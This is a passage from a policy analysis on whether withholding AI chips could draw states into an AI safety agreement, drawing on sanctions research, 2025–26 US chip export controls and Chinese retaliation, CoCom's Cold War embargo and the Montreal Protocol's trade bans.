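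### Do sanctions threats work?

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and, for the 2007 edition, Barbara Oegg. It scores each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the target moved towards what the sender wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. An episode is a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. By this measure, 34 percent of 204 episodes succeeded. Sanctions succeeded about half the time when the sender wanted a modest change of policy, and about 30 percent of the time when it wanted a major one.

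The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He argued in 1997 that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. Elliott objected that Pape counted only cases in which sanctions worked alone, whereas governments usually combine them with other pressure.

Both counts may miss the threats that work best. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner pointed out that if a target expects to give in eventually, it should do so before the sanctions start. The sender then never imposes them, and the episode may not enter the data. In American disputes over trade, labour and environmental rules, he found that targets conceded more at the threat stage than after sanctions began. A successful threat by an AI club would be just as easy to miss. But so is a bluff that the sender quietly drops, so the missing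 cases are not all evidence that threats work.

Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), is less encouraging for a club aimed at rivals. States are quickest to sanction their adversaries, but adversaries concede least because they expect further conflict and fear that any concession will weaken them in it. Allies concede more readily, but states are more reluctant to threaten them.

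Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, explain part of this resistance. A target gives in only if it believes that doing so will spare it the punishment. The power that makes a state's threat believable can also make its promise to spare the target less believable, because a strong state can easily make new demands later.

Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger modelled the same problem in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). A dominant state threatens to withhold inputs unless other countries accept demands that leave them worse off. A country accepts as long as the demands hurt it less than losing the inputs would, so the dominant state can keep raising them until the country gains almost nothing from the relationship. Governments that expect this buy from other suppliers or produce at home,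 even at a higher price. Each one that does so makes the common system less useful to the rest, and the world ends up more fragmented than any of them would want.

A hegemon can therefore gain by limiting its future demands in advance. An AI club would do this by fixing members' obligations in the agreement, so that they know C will not rise once they depend on the club's chips.

The hegemon's power in this model also grows steeply as its control of an input approaches 100 percent. With the trade elasticity of 5 from the earlier examples, losing the suppliers of half an input raises a buyer's costs by 15 percent. Losing the suppliers of 90 percent raises them by 58 percent, and losing 99 percent raises them by 151 percent. A government that distrusts the club can therefore gain a lot of protection by finding another source for a tenth of its supply.

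### Several denials ended within months

Governments have backed out of several recent denials of chips and related technology.

| Measure | Target | Time in force | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Most countries | None | The next administration declined to enforce it |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, April 2025 | China | About three months | Washington agreed to license sales |
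| Restrictions on chip-design software, May 2025 | China | About five weeks | A deal over rare earths |
| Taiwan's chip restrictions, September 2025 | South Africa | None | South Africa asked for talks |
| Affiliates Rule, September 2025 | Companies owned by blacklisted firms | Six weeks | A one-year trade truce |

The Trump administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule days before it was due to take effect, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*. The rule was not rescinded until November 2026, in a notice acknowledging that it "has never been enforced" (The Vanguard USA, 2026). By then, data centres renting chips to Chinese companies had spread through Southeast Asia.

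The Diffusion Rule's replacement is stricter in at least one respect. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export, as a small order, more than twice the new threshold without a licence. A government planning a data centre in early 2025 would have had to prepare for one set of limits, then none, then a different set.

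The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier controls. The licence requirement left the company with $4.5 billion of losses on stock and purchase commitments. The administration reversed itself three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. The US had not asked China for any commitment on AI safety, and China had not offered one.

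Taiwan's threat to restrict chip exports to South Africa shows how hard it can be to tell a success from a retreat. South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted it out of the capital, Pretoria. Taiwan announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 chip-related products to South Africa, then suspended the plan two days later, when South Africa asked to talk. Drezner could count those talks as a gain from the threat, made without withholding any chips. But South Africa had not agreed to drop its demands about the office, and it could retaliate because it is a major supplier of palladium, which chipmakers use.

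The table leaves out the denials that lasted. The United States has kept Nvidia's best chips from China since October 2022, under presidents of both parties. Nvidia pushed for permission to sell Blackwell chips there, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. An outsider could reasonably expect a club led by Washington to withhold the newest chips and bargain over those a generation or two older.

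### China refused many of the chips it could have had

In December 2025 Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that exports to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, and that a third party had to test the chips in the United States. Washington charged a 25 percent tariff when the chips entered the country for those tests, which let it collect money on exports despite the constitutional ban on taxing them.

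By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the export to China of 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports these figures from licensing records that a House committee released. None had shipped by then, and in July the head of BIS told the committee that very few had.

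China's government caused much of the delay. It had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security risks. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending October 2025. In August 2026 the government began allowing H200 imports case by case. ByteDance and Tencent could each use up to about 100,000 of the chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

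By November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales of H200s and related chips to China for the quarter that ended in October. That is $4,000 for each chip in Hong Kong, far below the normal price, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the 600,000 estimate is too high. On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why.

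Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government let in. Beijing may have been protecting Huawei's market. It may also have doubted that the supply would last, after Washington had banned one chip, allowed it again and taken a cut of the sales. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology, which gave Beijing another reason to limit imports. Whatever its motives, the Chinese government may value a club's offer of chips in return for safety commitments much less than Chinese companies would.

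### Retaliation with rare earths

China can retaliate against a denial of chips by withholding minerals. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers use all three. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

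In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals that go into strong magnets for cars, aircraft and missiles. A shortage of magnets soon forced Ford to close a Chicago car factory for a week. Washington restricted exports of chip-design software to China in May and lifted the restrictions in early July, as part of a deal to resume rare-earth shipments.

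The clearest test came that autumn, when BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on September 29. The rule extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they owned by half or more. Ten days later China added five more rare earths to its controls. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, much as the United States does with its foreign direct product rule. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused its October measures for a year. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period, even though American officials had long maintained that export controls were a security matter and not open to negotiation.

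China is still threatening to retaliate. Days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department announced its rule on cloud access. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated their understandings and warned of countermeasures. On November 24 it nevertheless extended the pause on its minerals ban, but only until January 27, and the wider truce runs out on January 10. Such short extensions let Beijing repeat the threat every few weeks. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical* (2026), notes that China's general licensing requirements also remain.

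Outsiders never retaliate in Nordhaus's model, and they retaliate only with trade taxes in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's. China instead withheld cheap materials that expensive production can't continue without, so the damage to the country imposing the penalty has little to do with the value of the trade in those materials. As long as chips are scarce and Nvidia can sell them to other customers, this retaliation is probably the largest cost of denying them to China.

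Few other outsiders could do anything similar. The club's threat is therefore most credible against states that control no supply bottleneck of their own, and most of those states have no frontier developers either. Members could make the threat against China more credible by stockpiling minerals and opening mines elsewhere, as Pax Silica's members hope to, but mines and refineries take years to build.

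### Nvidia's influence and the split in Washington

When a government refuses a sale, someone at home loses money, even if no other country retaliates. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful effort, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American customers first claim on AI chips, ahead of buyers in China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* quotes the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, as saying that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The approval of the H200 also followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang.

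Nvidia's allies in the administration argue that selling chips to China weakens China's incentive to make its own. Their opponents in Congress and parts of the government want to cut China off from advanced chips. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO Under Trump Pressure* describes a shift towards these opponents after the midterm elections and the revelations about Huang and Megaspeed's former executive. Yet *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump personally pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, which it did 11 days after he resigned.

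The November rule shows signs of the same split. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. WilmerHale reads this as evidence of disagreement within the government, and doubts that BIS has the legal power to impose all of the rule. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over such services.

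American policy loosened after lobbying and a trade truce, then tightened after a scandal and an election. China's conduct on AI safety played no visible part in either change. A state in China's position would learn that it might get chips by waiting or by threatening to withhold minerals, but not by accepting safety obligations.

### Friendly states have reason for doubt too

Late in November Nvidia told Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that it would not deliver advanced chips to them, according to a Financial Times report cited in Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The new rule only requires licences for these countries, but a supplier that fears penalties may stop selling while it works out what the rule allows. A government can therefore keep a promise of supply only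 if its exporters are willing to sell.

Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration less than two weeks earlier. Israel had signed it too, and Holland & Knight points out that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule. They face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. In June the suspension of Anthropic's two newest models had cut off customers in both allied and rival countries, although none of these states, including Singapore and Israel, had broken a promise to Washington.

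An ally that sees a 10 percent chance of such a cutoff each year would put its chance of getting through ten years without one at only about 35 percent. A brief interruption is a much smaller loss than L, so q falls by less than these odds imply. Chatham House still recommends that America's partners diversify because Washington is so unpredictable.

### Ways to bind the club

Governments could make both the threat and the promise more credible by giving up some of their freedom to change course.

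Legislation is the device closest to use in Washington. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and that the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location tracking or a similar safeguard. The revised MATCH Act would let foreign toolmakers service restricted machines in China only with American permission, instead of banning the work outright. A Brookings scholar explains in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that a president would have to veto military spending to stop these measures.

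Writing the penalty into law makes it harder to abandon for a trade deal, but also harder to lift as a reward. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade status to communist countries that restricted emigration. The US government found Russia in full compliance in 1994, but Congress did not repeal the restriction for Russia until 2012. A club's law banning sales to outsiders would also have to guarantee licences to states that join. Legislators would then have to define compliance years before they know which AI systems will matter.

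An automatic trigger takes the decision away from politicians when they are most tempted to back down. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let any of several parties start a 30-day countdown, after which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

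An AI club could stop issuing new chip licences to a member that refused an inspection, and issue them automatically to members that passed. Members could then no longer overlook a minor or mistaken breach. They would also need a trigger that inspectors can verify, such as a locked data centre, because a vaguer standard like "unsafe development" would return the decision to politicians.

With joint licensing, several governments would have to approve each exception. Suppose that in a given year each of three suppliers has a 30 percent chance of wanting to sell to an outsider. If any of them can do so alone, the chance of a sale is 66 percent. If all three must agree and they decide independently, it is less than 3 percent. The club could protect its members by also requiring all three to agree before cutting off a member's supply. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because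 the US government could put pressure on the others. Requiring agreement for a cutoff would also slow the club's response in an emergency, since one reluctant government could block a cutoff of chips to a member that was secretly training a prohibited model.

Paying exporters for lost sales would reduce their reason to lobby. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent, replacing the lost gross profit would cost $33 billion to $46 billion. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing grants for the entire industry over several years. Nvidia expects to lose no revenue while demand exceeds supply, so a government might owe it nothing until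 supply catches up, when the payments could be large.

Compensation uses money that a government could spend elsewhere, and companies may lobby to keep the payments after the denial has stopped being useful. Compensation also may not keep companies' support for the denial for long. When President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, his administration spent billions of dollars buying grain and supporting prices. Farmers still wanted their market back, and President Reagan lifted the embargo 15 months after it began, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan.

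## What did CoCom achieve by withholding technology?

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies withheld weapons and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet Union and its partners. They agreed on what to withhold through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), based in Paris. The Soviet Union could not get these goods by joining CoCom, so it faced an embargo rather than a penalty for staying out. An AI club can learn more from the cases of allies and neutral states, which could keep buying American technology if they limited their own sales to the East.

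### An embargo run by consensus

CoCom had no treaty and, at first, no official name. It eventually included every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia, and each member enforced the controls under its own law. The members kept three lists, for weapons, nuclear energy and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses). According to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, part of a 1987 study for the US government, members could add a good to the lists only if all of them agreed. They also had to agree unanimously before any of them could sell the most advanced listed goods to a communist country, but each government could license the least advanced ones on its own.

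Removing a good from the list also required unanimous agreement. In the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, the same panel objected that one government could keep a good on the list when the others no longer believed in controlling it, and that the others might then enforce the control carelessly.

A Soviet buyer could sometimes get an embargoed computer by accepting limits on its use or taking a weaker model. Each exception covered one sale and left the embargo in place. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom members stopped making such exceptions for the Soviet Union.

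Some communist states got better terms by breaking with Moscow. Yugoslavia left the Soviet bloc in 1948, and by 1951 the United States, Britain and France had lifted most of their restrictions on it. China faced tighter controls than the Soviet Union during the Korean War and for several years afterwards, but at the end of 1985 CoCom let members ship equipment in 27 categories to China, within technical limits, without asking one another first.

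This relaxation rewarded China for opposing the Soviet Union, but it probably did little to cause that opposition, since the two countries had fallen out more than two decades earlier. China had no written conditions to meet and no guarantee of further relaxation. Washington halted the process after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989, which had nothing to do with the Soviet Union.

CoCom's treatment of Hungary after the Cold War was closer to conditional denial. Hungary adopted its own export controls to stop Western technology from travelling further east, and in 1992 CoCom removed the country from its list of restricted destinations.

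### The Battle Act's unused penalty

The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act after its sponsor, required the president to end American military and economic aid to any country, including allies, that knowingly let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc. For goods other than arms and nuclear materials, he could continue the aid if stopping it would harm American security.

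Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion of American aid in 1949, so it had a lot to lose. But no president ever cut off a country's aid under the act. When Denmark delivered an oil tanker to the Soviet Union in 1952, President Truman let its aid continue, because weakening a NATO ally would have harmed the United States more than the tanker helped the Soviet Union.

The American threat to cut off aid may have worked even though it was never carried out. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, a Swedish economist who wrote the first full book on CoCom in 1968, thought that European governments complied largely because they feared losing aid. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno, in *Economic Containment* (1992), gives more weight to the Korean War, which persuaded those governments that the Soviet threat was urgent. The timing supports Mastanduno's view, since CoCom first cut its lists heavily in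 1954, a year after the fighting in Korea stopped, whereas American aid did not fall sharply until after 1955.

Mastanduno distinguishes economic warfare, which tries to weaken a rival's whole economy, from a strategic embargo, which withholds only what would help its armed forces. Mastanduno's *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (1990) notes that American officials generally wanted broader restrictions than their allies did. The historian Tor Egil Førland criticised Mastanduno's distinction, arguing that a good's strategic importance depends on how much it would cost the target to replace, and that an ordinary industrial good can be harder to replace than a weapon.

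### How neutral states came to comply

Sweden and Switzerland refused to join CoCom because membership would have compromised their neutrality. They could make many of the goods that its members no longer sold to the East. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how the United States dealt with them in 1951, and *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) covers a second campaign in the 1980s.

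| State | Threat or offer | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1951 | Washington limited and delayed sales of strategic materials | Promised not to re-export American strategic goods, and to avoid selling its own to the East where possible |
| Switzerland, 1951 | Washington blocked many Swiss purchases | Cut many strategic exports to the East to an "essential" level |
| Austria, 1984 | American officials warned that it would be left with "pastries and 1950s machinery" | Tightened its controls on re-exports |
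| Sweden, 1980s | It risked losing access to American technology | Had a defence agency check that companies did not re-export it |
| Finland, 1986–87 | Washington froze export licences, then offered the same treatment as CoCom members | Agreed to screen exports and share information about them |

In 1985 Congress turned part of this pressure into a standing offer. Under section 5(k) of the US export law, a country outside CoCom could be treated like a member if it put comparable restrictions on trade with communist countries. Its companies could then buy American technology quickly, without a licence for each order. Officials called this "Gold Card" status. Switzerland got it first and Finland second, in 1987.

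Finland had the most to lose by complying. It bordered the Soviet Union, and communist countries had bought a fifth to a quarter of its exports early in the Cold War. It had quietly blocked re-exports of Western technology for decades but refused to restrict exports of its own products. The conflict peaked over two deep-sea submersibles that the Finnish company Rauma-Repola agreed to build for the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The company told American intelligence officers about the project from the start. They raised no objection, perhaps because they doubted that the steel design would survive at a depth of six kilometres. In February 1986, once the design looked likely to work, the US government demanded that the company cancel the delivery. American officials feared that the Soviet navy could use the submersibles to cut cables or remove listening devices from the seabed.

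Washington stopped processing export licences for Finland until the two sides settled the matter. Rauma-Repola delivered the submersibles late and with reduced performance, and built no more. The two governments exchanged confidential letters in June 1987. The Finnish industry confederation took on screening export applications and warning the US embassy about sensitive sales, so the Finnish government could still say that it had not joined the embargo.

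Informal agreements made it easier for all these states to comply. They wanted to appear neutral, while Washington cared mainly about what they exported. Keeping the agreements secret therefore reduced C in the participation condition without reducing what the United States received. An AI agreement could not easily do the same, because its members would want to see one another's inspections.

P was high because no other country could replace American technology. Sweden's civil preparedness board said that an American embargo would send the country back to the age of the "horse and carriage". Each state that qualified for a Gold Card also put pressure on the rest, whose companies still had to wait for licences. Sweden complained to Washington when it found itself behind Switzerland and Finland.

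Jensen-Eriksen notes that each neutral state also bargained alone with Washington, while small CoCom members could join forces to block American proposals. The Swedish ball-bearing manufacturer SKF restricted its sales so strictly that Polish buyers got bearings from NATO countries instead.

CoCom's dealings with the neutral states are good evidence that a large supplier can change what other states export by threatening to withhold technology. They are weaker evidence that the same threat would bring states into an agreement on AI safety. The neutral states gave up some sales to a third party that many of their officials and businesspeople already distrusted, but none had to limit its own research, industry or armed forces.

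### The pipeline dispute of 1982

The United States had less success when it tried to stop Western Europe from helping build a Soviet gas pipeline. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred American companies from supplying equipment for the pipeline, which would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies were to supply the turbines for its pumping stations, using rotors designed by General Electric. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, even those that had already signed contracts.

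Britain, France, Italy and West Germany rejected the ban. The British government ordered companies not to comply, and the French government required the French subsidiary of the American company Dresser Industries to deliver the compressors it had promised. Washington responded by cutting several of the companies off from American exports. European leaders also pointed out that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union.

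Reagan gave way late that year and, according to the National Academies, agreed to lift the sanctions in exchange for a thorough allied review of trade with the East. The pipeline began carrying gas to Western Europe in 1984.

The same administration soon got its way with Austria and Finland, but the Europeans resisted successfully for three reasons. The pipeline promised them energy and jobs during a recession, which made C high. Four large governments also resisted together, and Washington could not cut off their industries without damaging NATO. Finally, Washington was asking them to punish the Soviet Union over Poland, which fell outside CoCom's purpose of withholding militarily useful technology.

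The allies continued to cooperate on that narrower purpose. By July 1984 they had agreed on new controls for computers, software and telecommunications, although these were looser than the US government wanted and left most personal computers unrestricted.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Companies in two member states committed the best-known breach of CoCom's rules. In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba, shipped four large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. The machines could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter, and CoCom banned their sale to the Soviet Union. The exporters got their licences by describing the machines as a simpler model.

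A former employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in late 1985, but Toshiba denied the report. The case did not become public until 1987, about four years after the last of the four machines arrived. A few months before the case became public, the National Academies had called CoCom "a reasonably effective, albeit imperfect, instrument of control."

Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan and Norway both tightened their export controls. Some members of Congress wanted to ban all Toshiba products from the United States. American companies that relied on Toshiba's components lobbied against this, and the law Congress passed in 1988 was much milder. For three years, it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and stopped the US government from buying from their parent companies, with some exceptions.

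How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is disputed. Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and Norwegian police found that companies in several other CoCom countries had sold the Soviet Union similar equipment. If this is right, the controls were already failing to keep such equipment out, and the outcry of 1987 exaggerated the damage done by a single sale.

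The scandal strengthened CoCom for a time. In January 1988, its 16 members agreed to tighten enforcement and shorten the list of controlled exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*.

### Did the embargo hold back Soviet computing?

Soviet engineers built some of the fastest computers in Europe in the early 1950s. At the end of the 1960s, their government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of large computers that IBM had announced in 1964. Soviet factories began producing the copies in about 1972, some eight years after IBM's announcement. By the late 1980s, Western estimates of the Soviet lag ranged from roughly five years for some chips to more than ten for the most powerful computers.

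These estimates measure the technology gap between the two sides, and the embargo was only one cause of it. A country that copies technology stays behind because it has to wait for the original and then work out how to make it. Soviet planners also rewarded factories more for quantity than for quality, and secrecy kept military advances out of civilian industry.

The Soviet Union could fall far behind in a technology even when CoCom's controls contributed little. In 1985, Americans made 37 billion intercity telephone calls, while people in the Soviet Union made 1.7 billion. Most of that difference must have had other causes, because CoCom's European members did not agree to restrict telecommunications exports until 1984.

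The embargo probably did more harm in chipmaking, where copying a design is not enough. East Germany spent heavily on making its own chips in the 1980s because it could not freely buy Western ones or the machines to make them. By the end of the decade, a 256-kilobit memory chip cost East Germany more than 500 marks to produce, while the same kind sold for about 5 West German marks on the world market. The East German mark was worth much less than the West German mark, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

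Soviet records obtained by French intelligence give some idea of how much controlled technology the Soviet Union acquired. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* reports that 70 percent of the Western items that Soviet agencies sought and acquired were under export controls. This share was the same in 1981–85 as in the previous five years, even though the controls had become stricter. However, the agencies met only about a third of their requirements each year, and intelligence sources estimated that they paid at least twice the market price for illegal dual-use technology. Buyers of smuggled AI chips in China pay a similar markup.

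The panel concluded that the controls raised the cost of acquiring technology but rarely prevented it. It did not know how much the resulting delays had held back Soviet weapons.

A 1985 Pentagon study estimated that if the United States had approved a set of rejected exports, the Soviet Union would have saved $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year and NATO would have had to spend about as much to respond. The panel gave these figures little weight because the study had not checked whether the Soviet Union could get the goods elsewhere or make use of them. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a much larger Pentagon figure, $20 billion to $50 billion a year, but the panel said the study's text did not support it.

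### What the controls cost American companies

Consultants to the National Academies estimated that the controls cost the US economy $9.3 billion and about 188,000 jobs in 1985. Lost exports made up $7.3 billion of that, although the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* described the whole amount as lost sales. Only $1.4 billion of the lost exports would have gone to the East, and the other $5.9 billion to Western customers, many of whom preferred suppliers with simpler rules.

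The consultants compared the American system with one in which every CoCom country applied the same rules. Their estimate therefore mostly measures what the United States lost by being stricter and slower than its allies, rather than the cost of denying technology to the Soviet Union. Members of an AI club could avoid much of this loss if they all applied the same rules, but a government that acted before its partners would incur it.

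Changes to US controls on scientific instruments provide firmer evidence. The United States removed controls from about half the categories in April 1984 and reimposed many of them eight months later. Exports rose to about 7 percent above what they would otherwise have been, then fell to 12 percent below.

Pentagon officials rejected the study. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Curbs Backed* (1987) quotes Stephen Bryen, who ran the Pentagon's trade security policy, as saying that the study's recommendations "would unwind what is a very effective program." But the panel wanted to keep the embargo, which it thought had a compelling justification. It proposed common controls on exports to the East and much freer trade among the countries that applied them. Countries that stayed outside would face strict controls themselves, so that they could not profit as "an island of unrestricted trading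 activity".

Congress took a step towards something close to a club, although the purpose was still to deny technology to a rival. It told the president to certify countries with adequate export controls. Most American exports to those countries would then need no licence. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the executive branch had not yet certified any country.

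### How AI chips compare

In some respects, AI chips are easier to withhold than the goods CoCom controlled. In 1985 about 40 percent of American manufactured exports required licences, and one customs officer told the panel that his colleagues spent most of their time "chasing after PCs". An AI club could concentrate on a few products from a handful of manufacturers.

Fast obsolescence also makes withholding chips more effective. An eight-year lag in copying a computer was serious in the 1970s, but it would be far worse for AI chips, which improve substantially every year or two. A smuggled chip loses its value sooner than a smuggled milling machine does. However, the club would have to update its control list much more often than CoCom, which by 1987 was reviewing each dual-use item about once every four years.

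CoCom's members agreed that the Soviet Union was a military threat, even when they argued about what to withhold. Today's chip suppliers do not share such a view of China, as the Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act shows. CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, a little over two years after the Soviet Union broke up. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, no member can veto another's sales.

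CoCom's members also gave up much less trade. The 1987 panel calculated that if the United States had supplied its usual share of the Soviet bloc's imports, it would have exported only $3 billion to $4 billion more a year, or 2 to 3 percent of its manufactured exports. By comparison, China alone provided 29 percent of ASML's sales in 2025.

Finally, the Soviet armed forces were the main customers for much of the technology that CoCom withheld, while Chinese demand for AI chips comes largely from internet companies. Denial therefore costs the club more in lost civilian sales and is harder to justify as a purely military precaution. But an offer to end it is also worth more to China than it would have been to the Soviet Union, because so many Chinese companies could use the chips profitably.

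## Have treaties won members by cutting off supplies?

The Montreal Protocol, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the rules on nuclear exports let the states they restricted regain supplies by accepting their terms, unlike CoCom's embargo on the Soviet Union. These three are therefore the closest precedents for withholding chips, cloud and models from states until they join an AI agreement. Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. But its members also threatened to stop buying what outsiders made, and this seems to have mattered more than the loss of supplies.

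### What the Montreal Protocol withheld

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At the time, CFCs cooled refrigerators, and manufacturers used them to make foam and clean circuit boards. American companies sold just over $500 million of CFCs a year, but $28 billion of goods and services depended on them, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

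Article 4 of the treaty restricts trade with nonmembers:

- From January 1990, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs and of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers.
- From January 1993, they had to ban exports of the same chemicals. In the original text, UNEP's *Article 4*, this applied only to developing-country members, but a 1990 amendment extended it to all of them.
- By May 1993, they had to ban imports of listed products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.
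- They also had to consider banning goods made with CFCs but containing none, such as electronics. In 1993 their experts advised that detecting the traces would cost far more than it was worth, and members dropped the idea.

A country could escape these bans without joining if members agreed that it was meeting the treaty's limits. Members applied this exemption to Colombia in 1992, in a decision listed alongside UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*.

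The treaty also let developing countries that joined keep buying CFCs while they switched to something else. They had ten more years than rich countries to phase out the chemicals, and rich members could exceed their production limits by up to 15 percent of their baseline to supply them.

### Why members may never have to use a ban

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, explains why such a ban can bring every country into a treaty. Each country would otherwise do best by free-riding, but the ban makes it want to be on the same side as most of its trading partners. Barrett compares this to a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do.

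Suppose ten countries each earn 10 a year from trading the relevant goods with each of the others. Joining has a net cost of 30, and members do not trade with outsiders. These invented numbers show how a country's choice changes as others join.

| Other countries already inside | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 − 30 = 0 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 |
| 9 | 90 − 30 = 60 | 0 |

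Once more than six of the ten countries have joined, each remaining country does better by joining too. When all ten have joined, none is punished. But if fewer than six have joined, members do better by leaving, so the treaty needs a large group to start with. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once it had at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled.

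The threat also has to be credible. In the example, each member gives up 10 a year by refusing to trade with the last outsider. Refusing benefits the member only if it would lose more than 10 from open trade, for instance because CFC factories would move to the outsider and undo the members' cuts. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that the Montreal threat was credible because it prevented this relocation. He also warns that penalties usually become less credible as they become more severe.

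The import ban on CFCs took effect while South Korea, China and India were still outside the treaty, so Barrett's claim that members never imposed the restrictions is not quite right. But the heavier bans of 1993 came after all three had joined. By late 1997 the treaty had 163 members, and the 24 states outside it had a combined population of only about 120 million.

### Who joined because of the bans?

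South Korea is the best evidence that the Montreal Protocol's trade threat worked. Losing imported CFCs would not have hurt it for long, because it made 36 percent of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, and the OECD thinks it could probably have become self-sufficient. Its exports were much more exposed, because the treaty threatened their access to American and European markets. Electronics exports alone brought in $13.5 billion in 1989, equal to roughly 5 or 6 percent of national output. South Korea joined in February 1992.

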